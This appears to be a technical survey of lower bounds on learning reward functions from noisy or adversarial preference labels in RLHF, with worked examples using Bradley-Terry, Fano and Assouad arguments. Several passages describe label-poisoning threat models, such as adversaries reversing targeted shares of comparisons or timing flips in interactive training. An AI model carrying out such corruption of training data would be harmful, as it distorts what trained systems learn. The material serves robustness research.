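# Lower Bounds on Learning from Noisy or Adversarial Human Preference Labels

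## What a lower bound on preference learning says

Preference learning is the problem of inferring what people value from the choices they make between options. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. People mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and each recorded choice is called a preference label. A program uses these labels to fit a reward function, which gives every answer a numerical score. Further training then steers the model toward high-scoring answers.

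Labels are often wrong, and theorems in statistics and machine learning describe how much wrong labels limit learning. A lower bound is a theorem that no learning method can guarantee an error below some amount, given the number and quality of the labels. Some label errors only slow learning down, and more labels make up for them, but others leave an error floor, which is error that remains however many labels people supply.

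### From choices to rewards

Suppose the prompt asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet, and a labeller sees answer a and answer b. The labeller could give each a mark out of ten, but annotators find comparing easier than scoring, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out. The usual account of how the labeller chooses is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward r, and

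P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the probability that a labeller prefers a is 0.73. So about 27 labels in every 100 favour the worse answer, even if every labeller is honest and careful. With a reward difference of 0.2 the probability drops to 0.55, and with a difference of 3 it rises to 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. We therefore can't determine the absolute level of the rewards from any number of labels.

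The link function turns a reward difference into a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic curve above. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, allow a family of link functions F and require that F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so that the order of the answers doesn't matter. Their family includes Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal distribution and turns a difference of 1 into a probability of 0.84. The margin, g, is the probability of favouring the better option minus one half. For the carpet answers under Bradley-Terry, g is 0.23.

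A learner also needs a restricted set of possible reward functions, called the hypothesis class. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the reward to be a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. For a language model, these features are usually the output of the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. Shah and colleagues instead give each of d items its own score, and require the scores to sum to zero and none to exceed B in absolute value. In both cases d is the dimension of the class.

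Shah and colleagues prove that without the cap B, the worst-case error grows without limit. The worse item wins about once in 22,000 comparisons when the reward difference is 10 and about once in 500 million when it is 20, so a thousand labels will almost certainly look the same in both cases.

### What counts as loss

An error in the fitted rewards does harm only if it changes which answers the system gives. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure a performance gap, which is the reward of the best answer minus the reward of the answer the learner picks, averaged over prompts. A learner that picks the worse carpet answer on one prompt in ten and the best answer on the rest has a gap of 0.1.

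Sample complexity is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated probability, such as a gap below 0.05 with probability 95%. It follows from the rate at which the error shrinks. If the gap shrinks like √(d/n) for n labels, the number of labels needed grows like d divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

Regret suits a learner that chooses its questions as it goes. It is the total reward lost, over all rounds, by not choosing the best option each time. In the version that Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, use, the learner picks two options in each of T rounds, sees which one wins, and loses

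2r(best) − r(first option) − r(second option).

If the best answer has reward 2, comparing it with an answer of reward 1 adds 1 to the learner's regret. The learner has to incur regret to get information, because a round adds no regret only when it compares the best answer with itself or an equally good one, and then the label provides almost no information.

### Every learner, some instance

An instance is one complete way the world could be: a reward function from the class, together with the process that produces the labels. Take any learner and find the instance on which its expected error is largest. Then look for the learner whose largest error is smallest. The result is the minimax risk:

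minimax risk = inf over learners of ( sup over instances of expected error ).

Here "inf" and "sup" are, in effect, minimum and maximum. *Fundamental Limits of Adversarial Learning* (Xu, Bello and Honorio, 2020) credits Abraham Wald with first suggesting the criterion in 1939.

A lower bound on the minimax risk has the form "for every learner there exists an instance on which its error is at least this much". The instance may be different for each learner. No single instance is hard for every learner, because some learner ignores all labels and always gives the answer that is correct for that instance. For example, a learner that always declares answer a the best makes no error when a is the best, though it does badly in general. A lower bound therefore rules out a guarantee of smaller error over the whole class of instances, but it cannot show that a particular dataset is hard.

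A lower bound for "every learner" applies only to a specified class of learners. The bound in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) covers every estimator that works from pairwise preferences over answers from a fixed base policy, meaning the model before preference training. It does not cover a learner that can improve its model and collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers. The bound in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies only to algorithms that meet a formal privacy guarantee.

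A lower bound also depends on the choice of loss. Traditional lower bounds in reinforcement learning put regret at order √T or more, while *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* cites algorithms whose regret grows only like log(T). These results are consistent because the newer ones use a different objective, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the learner strays from a reference model.

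An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's error is at most some amount on every instance in the class. It shows that this error is achievable, but another algorithm might do better. A proof that one algorithm fails is a third kind of result, though papers often call it a lower bound too. Zhu and colleagues prove all three for the same task, which makes the differences easy to see.

They begin with maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the reward weights that make the observed labels most probable. Their modified version, pessimistic maximum likelihood, lowers the scores of answers about which the comparisons give little information. Leaving out a term for the confidence level, their upper bound on this method's performance gap is a constant times √(d/n) times a factor for coverage (how well the compared options represent those the best policy would choose).

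There is a problem with four possible answers on which the plain version's expected gap is at least 0.1 for any number of labels n above one. This error floor comes from the algorithm, because the pessimistic version's gap on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n.

Their minimax lower bound shows that, when the coverage factor is capped at Λ, every learner has a gap of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some instance, provided that d exceeds 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough. This matches the upper bound's dependence on n, d and coverage, so no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions. The constants can be large, however, and the upper bound includes a factor of about 150 when rewards may range from −5 to 5.

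Shah and colleagues prove that plain maximum likelihood is minimax optimal up to constants, with squared error of order d/n, when the task is to estimate the scores and errors count in proportion to how often people compared the items concerned. It fails in the example of Zhu and colleagues because the loss there depends on picking the single best answer.

The lower bounds in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) apply only to existing exploration strategies, not to every possible learner. The paper also presents a new algorithm with its own regret guarantee, but leaves open whether any learner could beat that guarantee.

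### Telling two coins apart

Most lower bounds rest on the observation that if two instances produce nearly the same labels, no learner can distinguish them, and whatever it does will be wrong in one of them. To make this precise, we need to measure how close the labels are. A label on a fixed pair of answers is a coin toss, so we can define the two standard measures using two coins, where the first lands heads with probability p and the second with probability q.

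Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two coins,

TV = |p − q|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two coins limits how well an observer can tell them apart. The observer sees the result of one toss and guesses which coin was used. Under any guessing rule, the chance of error when the first coin is used plus the chance of error when the second is used is at least 1 − TV. If the coins land heads with probabilities p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the distance is 0.2 and the two chances add up to at least 0.8. When either coin is equally likely to be used, even an observer who knows p and q is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time.

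KL divergence measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for one distribution against another. For two coins, with natural logarithms,

KL(p ‖ q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The ratio p/q is how much better the first coin explains a head than the second does. The formula averages the logarithm of such ratios over tosses of the first coin. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, an unreviewed working paper, works out the case of two coins that lean equally far in opposite directions, p = 1/2 + g and q = 1/2 − g:

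KL = 2g · log((1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)) ≤ 8g²/(1 − 4g²).

This comes to 0.081 for g = 0.1 and 0.020 for g = 0.05. Halving the margin cuts the evidence per label to about a quarter, and this quadratic dependence on the margin appears in sample complexities throughout the subject.

KL divergence adds up over independent labels, so a hundred tosses at g = 0.1 have a total divergence of 100 × 0.081 = 8.1. Total variation does not add up like this, since it can never exceed 1, but it translates into a probability of error. A typical proof therefore sums the KL divergence over the labels and then converts the total into a probability of guessing wrong. The two-point method, which compares just two instances, works this way.

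### Four kinds of label error

In this section, a label error is a departure from the probabilities that the link function gives. The 27 labels in 100 that favour the worse carpet answer are therefore not errors, because the Bradley-Terry model accounts for them. If the link function is known, a learner can use their frequency to infer the size of the reward difference.

Independent random flips are the mildest form of label corruption. Each label is reversed with probability η, the flip rate, regardless of the prompt or whether other labels were flipped. For example, a labeller who accidentally clicks the wrong button one time in twenty has η = 0.05. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study this model with η below one half in *Provably Robust DPO*. Some systems flip labels on purpose, so that nobody can be sure what any one person chose. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*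 (2025) analyses these privacy flips and accidental flips with the same mathematics.

In the corrupted-share model, an adversary alters up to a fraction ε of a finished dataset. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), the attacker inspects all the data first and may change the compared items as well as the labels. For example, if a contractor holds 10,000 comparisons and reverses 200 of them, all on questions about one company's products, ε is 0.02. Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Mandal and colleagues call their model Huber contamination, although in Peter Huber's original version records are corrupted at random. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses the term "strong adversary" for an attacker who chooses adaptively which labels to corrupt.

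A flip budget applies to interactive learning, where the adversary may reverse at most C labels in total over the T rounds. In the setting of Di and colleagues, the adversary sees the pair the learner has chosen and the true label before deciding whether to reverse it. For example, a website might show visitors two answers and use earlier votes to pick the next pair, while a group of users who can make 200 reversals waits for the rounds where a reversal does the most damage. A false label here can also change which pair the learner asks about next, which can't happen with a finished dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses "budgeted" for attacks on a fixed dataset, but this report calls those a corrupted share.

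Labels can be systematically biased without an adversary. On some inputs the errors point the same way each time, so collecting more labels does not average them out. For example, labellers who cannot check answers about tax law may keep choosing the more confident one, even when it is wrong. Gaikwad models this by letting labels lean toward the worse option on a share α of inputs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip vary with the input and exceed one half, at which point most labels are wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI judge's labels as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and those of people.

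The four kinds of error lead to different kinds of bound, and they are easy to confuse because many papers use ε for them. Each symbol below has one meaning from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other notation in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| n, T | number of labels; number of rounds of interaction | |
| d | dimension of the hypothesis class | |
| g | margin | ε in Gaikwad |
| η | flip rate | ε in Chowdhury and colleagues |
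| ε | corrupted share of a fixed dataset | α in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* |
| C | flip budget | also an unnamed constant in many theorems |
| α | share of inputs with systematic bias | a coverage constant in Mandal and colleagues |

Elsewhere ε denotes the strength of a privacy guarantee, as in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, or the accuracy a learner aims for, as in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. κ is nearly as ambiguous, denoting a KL divergence in Gaikwad and the smallest slope of the link function in Di and colleagues.

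## Random flips and the two-point method

The two-point method, which compares two instances, goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Xu and colleagues prove a general version. The argument for a single pair of answers is short, and random flips change only one number in it.

### From two worlds to lost reward

Suppose again that a learner has to choose between two answers about a carpet stain. In world 1, answer a is better and each label favours a with probability 1/2 + g. In world 2, answer b is better and each label favours a with probability 1/2 − g. The learner knows g and that one of these worlds is real, but not which one. Assuming this knowledge strengthens the result, since a learner that knows less can't do better. The learner receives n independent labels and picks an answer.

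Each label has the divergence KL = 2g · log((1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)) given earlier, and n labels have n times as much, which comes to 1.62 for twenty labels at g = 0.1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality turns a divergence into a limit on the total variation distance. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces it to work that Bretagnolle and Huber published in 1978 and 1979:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)) ≤ 1 − ½ exp(−KL).

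The learner's chances of error in the two worlds add up to at least 1 − TV, and therefore to at least ½ exp(−n · KL). The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so for every learner

larger error probability ≥ ¼ exp(−n · KL).

To derive the inequality, let p and q be the probabilities of a given sequence of n labels in worlds 1 and 2. The sum of the smaller of p and q over all sequences is 1 − TV, the overlap of the two worlds. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the overlap is at least half the square of the sum of √(pq). That sum equals the average of √(q/p) in world 1. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so the sum is at least exp(−n · KL/2), and squaring and halving this bound gives the result. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* finishes its derivation with the same step.

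Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), is the better-known conversion. It is useless once the divergence reaches 2, because the right-hand side is then at least 1 and TV never exceeds 1. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber bound because it stays below 1 whenever the divergence is finite. Pinsker's bound is tighter up to a divergence of about 1.594, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

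If g = 0.1 and the learner may err at most 5% of the time, both inequalities require at least 20 labels. If it may err at most 1% of the time, Bretagnolle-Huber requires at least 40 labels and Pinsker only 24. Pinsker never requires more than 25, however small the permitted error. *Fano's inequality for random variables* improves the constant ½ in the weaker form of Bretagnolle-Huber to about 0.69, which raises the requirement at 5% error from 20 labels to 24.

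If the rewards of the two answers differ by Δ, a wrong pick loses Δ, so in one of the two worlds the learner loses at least (Δ/4) · exp(−n · KL) on average. Xu and colleagues cover learners that estimate a quantity instead of picking an answer. They turn any estimate into a guess by choosing the world whose true value is nearer to it. If that guess is wrong, the estimate must be off by at least half the distance between the two true values. A sufficiently accurate estimator would therefore guess the right world more reliably than the bound on error probabilities allows.

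Whoever constructs the two worlds is free to choose Δ. A large Δ makes mistakes expensive but easy to avoid, and with a tiny Δ the learner will often be wrong at almost no cost. Under the Bradley-Terry model the logarithm in the KL formula is just Δ, and the divergence per label is at most Δ²/2. The loss is then at least (Δ/4) · exp(−nΔ²/2), which is largest at Δ = 1/√n:

lost reward ≥ 0.15/√n.

With 400 labels, for instance, the hard pair differs by 0.05 in reward, and every learner loses at least 0.0075 on average in one of the two worlds. This lower bound shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as in the upper bounds of Zhu and colleagues, and it comes from ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness even when no labels are flipped.

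### What flips do to the margin

Now reverse each label with probability η. A label favours the better answer if it started out right and stayed as it was, or started out wrong and got reversed:

(1 − η)(1/2 + g) + η(1/2 − g) = 1/2 + (1 − 2η)g.

A flip rate of η multiplies the margin by 1 − 2η and doesn't change the rest of the argument. By the KL formula, flips reduce the evidence in a label to at most (1 − 2η)² of its clean value. The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². The table uses g = 0.1 and a maximum error of 5%.

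| Flip rate η | Remaining margin | KL per label | Labels the bound requires | Labels a majority vote needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0811 | 20 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.0289 | 56 | about 190 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.0032 | 503 | about 1,690 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The last column shows how loose the bound is. In this symmetric problem, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than a majority vote. With 20 clean labels, a majority vote is still wrong about 19% of the time, so the true requirement is more than three times the number the bound gives. The ratio hardly changes from row to row, so the bound has the effect of η right and only the constant wrong. This looseness is typical of the two-point method and is a reason not to use such bounds to plan how many labels to buy.

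At η = 0.5 every label is a fair coin toss in both worlds, so the learner can't do better than guessing. Above 0.5 the labels become informative again, provided the learner knows that most of them are reversed, because it can flip every label and proceed as if the flip rate were 1 − η.

The bound on lost reward changes in the same way. The hardest reward difference becomes 1/((1 − 2η)√n), and every learner loses at least 0.15/((1 − 2η)√n) in one of the worlds. At η = 0.4, this bound is five times the bound without flips. It still falls toward zero as the number of labels grows, so random flips with probability below one half slow learning but don't create an error floor.

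### Learners that reach this rate

The first guarantee of this kind for a practical training method on language models came in 2024. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without fitting a separate reward function first. Its loss L is small when the model already leans toward the answer that the label favours. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced it with a corrected loss, which they call robust DPO:

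[(1 − η) · L(label as recorded) − η · L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2η).

The average of this corrected loss over the random flips equals the loss on the clean labels. At η = 0.4 the two weights are 3 and −2, so training adds three times the loss on each recorded label and subtracts twice the loss on its reverse. These large weights of opposite sign make each label's contribution noisier, so the learner needs more labels to average the noise out.

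For models whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted parameters is at most of order (1/(1 − 2η)) · √(d/n). If the recorded comparisons cover the features well, the lost reward is of the same order, so learning again requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as with clean data. The dependence on η and n agrees with the two-point bound. That bound lacks the √d factor because two instances are too few to show how the difficulty grows with dimension. Recovering it requires the bounds with many hypotheses in the next section. The constant in the upper bound grows exponentially with the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and for a general neural network the bound has a further term that doesn't vanish as n grows.

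Without the correction, ordinary DPO fits the recorded frequencies, so with unlimited data on one pair it learns a margin of (1 − 2η)g. Conservative DPO, an older remedy, averages the losses for the recorded and reversed labels with weights 1 − η and η, which shrinks the margin again, to (1 − 2η)²g. If 20% of the labels are flipped for the carpet answers, whose true reward difference is 1, all three methods still rank the better answer first, but robust DPO learns a difference of 1, ordinary DPO 0.57 and conservative DPO 0.34.

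Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, a small model even then, by training it to write positive completions of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs and reversed each label with probability 0.4. Before the flips, the labels always favored the review with the higher classifier score, so the margin was 0.5. The flips reduced it to 0.1. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO on the flipped labels had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83, which is the order the shrinkage would suggest.

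But when they fitted a separate reward function and then used reinforcement learning, the conservative loss did better than the ordinary one (0.87 against 0.78, with 0.94 for the corrected loss), so shrinkage can't fully explain the results. These experiments also supplied the flip rate, which the theory assumes is known. On a real dialogue dataset, where nobody knows the rate, they assumed 0.1. For Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, and ordinary DPO improved it by 45.8%.

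Im and Li examine how well standard losses, including that of DPO, work without any correction for noise in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). They measure the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly. They assume that the network's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, with opposite correct preferences in each. A parameter γ describes how tightly each cluster is packed.

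Their theorem sets a threshold for the flip rate η, which lies below one half by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n/n). Below this threshold, the share of wrong rankings is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of coordinates in a representation. This bound doesn't depend on the flip rate. With d = 4,096, as in the Llama models, and γ = 0.5, the exponent is about −82, so flips below the threshold do practically no harm. Near η = 0.5, the error rises almost linearly toward one half.

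Solving the threshold for n gives a requirement of order 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), ignoring logarithms. This many samples suffice for Im and Li's guarantee, but a different learner might need fewer. Their statement that the number of samples grows "at least" at this rate therefore does not establish a lower bound. The guarantee also covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. This restriction probably matters a good deal, because a network trained until it fits every label will also fit the flipped ones.

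The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and two sets of statements from Anthropic's model evaluations, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on statements about willingness to make acausal trades than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. The average representations of the positive and negative examples were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 apart in the second. This distance also depends on the model. For the second set, it was 3.3 in a smaller Llama model and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned one, which was the most robust to flips.

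*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The same scaling trend appeared as with noiseless labels, with a slightly looser fit, although the paper's theory predicts the trend under noise only with more comparisons. If the wrong labels had been uniform flips, the 1/(1 − 2η)² factor would require about nine times as many labels. However, they came from the Bradley-Terry model, which produces most of its wrong labels on nearly tied pairs, where a mistake does little harm.

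### When the flip rate is unknown or uneven

Outside an experiment, the learner doesn't know η. It can still find out which of two answers is better, because a majority vote works for any flip rate below one half. But it can't determine the size of the reward difference from labels on that pair alone, however many it collects. If 56% of labels favour answer a, the cause could be a margin of 0.06 without flips, a margin of 0.1 with η = 0.2, or a margin of 0.3 with η = 0.4.

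Comparisons among three or more answers can reveal random flips if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose the reward drops by 1 from answer a to b and by another 1 from b to c, and each label is flipped with probability η = 0.1. Then labels favour a over b 68.5% of the time, and b over c equally often. A learner who assumed no flips would conclude that labels favour a over c 82.5% of the time. The true figure is 80.5%, and the difference reveals the flips. However, reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points takes well over a thousand labels, and a slightly wrong link function could produce a difference of the same size.

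*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate η from preference labels. It fits the reward on some of the comparisons and estimates η on held-out ones. Using the same comparisons for both steps underestimates η, presumably because the reward was fitted to some of the flipped labels. The method must assume that η is below one half, because reversing every reward and replacing η by 1 − η leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

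An error in the estimated rate does the most damage when the true rate is high. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) studies a related correction for rewards of 0 or 1, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. The correction divides by one minus the sum of the two rates. If both rates are 0.1 and the learner estimates 0.05 for each, it divides by 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the corrected rewards are about 11% too small in scale. If both are 0.4 and the learner estimates 0.35, it divides by 0.3 instead of 0.2, and they are a third too small. To estimate the rates accurately, the paper sets aside a subset of the data balanced between positive and negative cases, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the smaller group.

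The flip rate may also differ from one label to the next. Im and Li remark that their theorem then applies with the average rate, since their proof only needs to control how many labels are wrong. This is reasonable when the rates don't depend on the content of the prompts. But an average of 0.2 could mean a rate of 0.6 on a third of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Most labels on that third are wrong, and a learner flexible enough to treat those prompts separately will learn the wrong preference there. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this systematic bias.

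If the rate varies but stays below one half everywhere, the question is how many inputs come close to one half. Statisticians describe this with the Tsybakov noise condition, whose exponent (τ here) runs from 0, where nearly random labels may be common, to 1, where the labels on every input keep some fixed distance from a coin toss. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) shows that the best achievable excess error is of order

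((d + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2 − τ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is. The lower bound was already known, and the new upper bound removes a logarithmic gap that had been open for decades. Halving the error takes twice as many labels when τ = 1 and four times as many when τ = 0.

When the theorem is applied to preferences, excess error measures only additional disagreement with the recorded labels. If flips have brought the labels on some prompt to 51 against 49, a mistake on that prompt adds almost nothing to the excess error, even though the two answers may differ greatly in reward.

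### Flips added for privacy

Sometimes the flips are deliberate. In randomised response, a technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965, each person's true answer is reversed at random before it leaves their hands. According to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, this is the standard way to protect preference labels. The label is locally private at level ρ if either report is at most e^ρ times as likely under one true answer as under the other. Randomised response achieves this with

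η = 1/(1 + e^ρ), so that 1 − 2η = (e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1).

The two-point bound then applies unchanged, and η is known because the system's designer sets it. At ρ = 1, the flip rate is 0.27 and the learner needs 4.7 times as many labels. At ρ = 0.1, which gives much stronger protection, the flip rate is 0.475 and the learner needs about 400 times as many. For small ρ, this factor is close to 4/ρ². *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* studies such labels under linear reward models. It also studies the case where an adversary corrupts them as well, which belongs with the corrupted-share results.

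Central privacy works differently. A trusted party holds the true records and adds noise during training, so that the released model would have come out much the same if any one record had been different. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* protects the prompt and both answers together with the label, and proves a minimax lower bound for every algorithm that satisfies this requirement at level ρ. Once n exceeds constants times d and d/ρ, the bound is, up to logarithms,

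lost reward ≥ constant × max( d/n, d/(n²ρ²) ).

The error shrinks as d/n rather than √(d/n) because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The first term is the error from learning from finitely many comparisons, and the second is the error added by privacy. The second falls faster and is smaller than the first beyond about 1/ρ² records. With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 records, it is a hundredth of the first, ignoring constants. Under local privacy at the same level, 10,000 flipped labels provide no more evidence about a pair than 25 clean ones. Avoiding local privacy therefore greatly reduces the data needed, but it requires people to trust whoever holds their records.

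The proof is again a two-point argument. The two instances agree except on one rare prompt, where they have different best answers. Even if that prompt appears in the data, the privacy requirement stops the released model from depending strongly on the few records that contain it, so the model can't differ much between the two instances. The paper also gives an algorithm that adds noise only while fitting the reward function, and its guarantee matches the lower bound up to logarithms once n exceeds roughly d/ρ. For smaller n, the lower bound weakens to 1/(nρ) wherever this is larger than d/n, while the guarantee stays at d/(n²ρ²). The best achievable error in that range remains open.

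## How the size and shape of the hypothesis class enter

The two-point bound on lost reward, 0.15/√n, lacks the factor √d that appears in the guarantees for pessimistic maximum likelihood and robust DPO. This is because the learner only has to decide which of two worlds it is in, which is a single yes-or-no question no matter how large the class containing them is.

### Why two worlds are too few

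Suppose prompts come in 100 equally common types, such as stain removal or tax law, and each type has two standard answers, one better than the other. Every label has a margin of 0.1, so it favours the better answer with probability 0.6. We want the learner to pick the wrong answer on at most 5% of the types, on average. If the types are unrelated, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of correct answers.

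A two-point argument uses only two of the possible worlds. If they differ on all 100 types, a label on any type helps to tell them apart, and the lower bound is 20 labels, the same as for a single prompt. If they differ on only one type, about one label in 100 is informative, but a learner that gets this type wrong has an error of 1%, which is within the limit. For worlds that differ on k types, with labels spread evenly, the average error in the worse world is at least (k/100) · ¼ · exp(−nk · KL/100). The resulting lower bound is largest when k is about 54, where it is 23 labels, only slightly more than 20.

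The true requirement is far higher. Twenty labels leave at least 80 types unlabeled, and the learner can only guess on those. The best it can do is use one label on each of 20 types, which gives an average error of 48%.

### Assouad's lemma: many separate questions

Assouad's lemma uses all the worlds at once. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) lists it with Le Cam's and Fano's lemmas as a general technique for proving such bounds. The lemma describes each world by a string of d zeros and ones, here one digit for each type. The loss must be a sum over the digits, as the share of wrong types is.

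Suppose that a fair coin toss for each type decides which answer is better. For any type j, fixing the correct answers on the other 99 types leaves two worlds that differ only on type j, so a learner can distinguish the worlds using only the labels on that type. If there are n_j of these labels, the two-point argument shows that the chance of error on type j, averaged over the two worlds, is at least ¼ · exp(−n_j · KL). This bound holds whatever the correct answers on the other types are, so it also holds on average over all 2¹⁰⁰ worlds.

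It remains to average over the types. Because the exponential curve is convex, the average of these bounds is smallest when every type gets the same number of labels, n/100. Therefore

average error ≥ ¼ · exp(−n · KL/100).

A learner's error in its worst world is at least its average error, so this is a minimax lower bound. An average error of at most 0.05 requires exp(−n · KL/100) ≤ 0.2, which means n ≥ 100 · log(5)/0.0811. Any learner therefore needs at least 1,985 labels to reach that error.

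Suppose instead that one shared parameter determines the preferred answer for all 100 types. For example, each type might have a short answer and a long one, and people might either always prefer the short one or always prefer the long one. Then there are only two worlds, and every label helps to tell them apart. The exponent becomes n · KL, and the bound requires log(5)/0.0811 labels, or 20. With ten such parameters, each covering ten types, it requires 199. The prompts and label quality are the same in all three cases, so the hypothesis class alone accounts for the difference.

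As with a single prompt, the lower bound of 1,985 labels is below what a simple method needs. A separate majority vote for each type takes 67 labels, or about 6,700 in total. A learner that chooses which type to ask about can stop asking about a type once one answer leads by seven or eight labels, so it needs about 3,300 labels in total on average. The lower bound covers this learner too, because the average number of labels per type is still n/100.

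The same argument recovers the missing √d. Let the two answers of each type differ in reward by Δ under the Bradley-Terry model. With d types, the average lost reward is at least (Δ/4) · exp(−nΔ²/(2d)), which is largest at Δ = √(d/n):

lost reward ≥ 0.15 · √(d/n).

With 10,000 labels and 100 types, the hard instances have reward differences of 0.1, and every learner loses at least 0.015 per prompt on one of them. Random label flips at rate η divide the bound by 1 − 2η, as before. The resulting bound depends on n, d and η in the same way as the guarantee for robust DPO under good coverage.

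### Fano's inequality and packings

Fano's inequality works for any list of M worlds, whereas Assouad's lemma needs a loss that splits into separate questions. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe Fano's inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving lower bounds, and perhaps the most versatile.

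Choose one of the M worlds at random. The uncertainty about which one it is, measured as entropy, is log M. The labels reduce this uncertainty by an amount I on average, called the mutual information. After the learner has guessed, we can resolve what is left in two steps. We ask whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most log 2. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, we ask which other world is the true one, and this accounts for at most log M. So log M − I is at most log 2 + P · log M, and rearranging gives

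P ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M.

To use this, we need an upper bound on the mutual information I. It is at most the average KL divergence between the label distributions of two worlds, and for independent labels we can add up the contributions from each label. If every label has a margin of exactly 0.1, each contributes at most 0.0201, the KL divergence of a 60:40 coin from a fair one.

Suppose the learner has to identify the true reward function among 1,024 candidates with at most a 5% chance of error. By Fano's inequality, it needs at least 293 labels. Squaring the number of candidates, to about a million, raises this minimum to 620. The minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

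The inequality has two weaknesses. When M = 2, its right-hand side is never positive, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend keeping the exact entropy of the error instead of replacing it with log 2. The bound also grows too slowly as the permitted error shrinks. With 1,024 candidates, reducing that error from 5% to 1% raises the requirement only from 293 labels to 307, whereas the two-point bound doubles from 20 to 40.

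To turn a learner's estimate of the reward function into a guess about which world is the true one, we use a packing, which is a set of M reward functions of which any two are at least δ apart. We guess the member nearest to the estimate, and this guess is right whenever the estimate is off by less than δ/2. A wrong guess therefore means the estimate is off by at least δ/2, so the expected squared error is at least (δ/2)² · P, where P is the probability of a wrong guess. A good packing has many members that are far apart in error but produce nearly the same labels. These aims conflict, and Scarlett and Cevher call the choice of packing "somewhat of an art".

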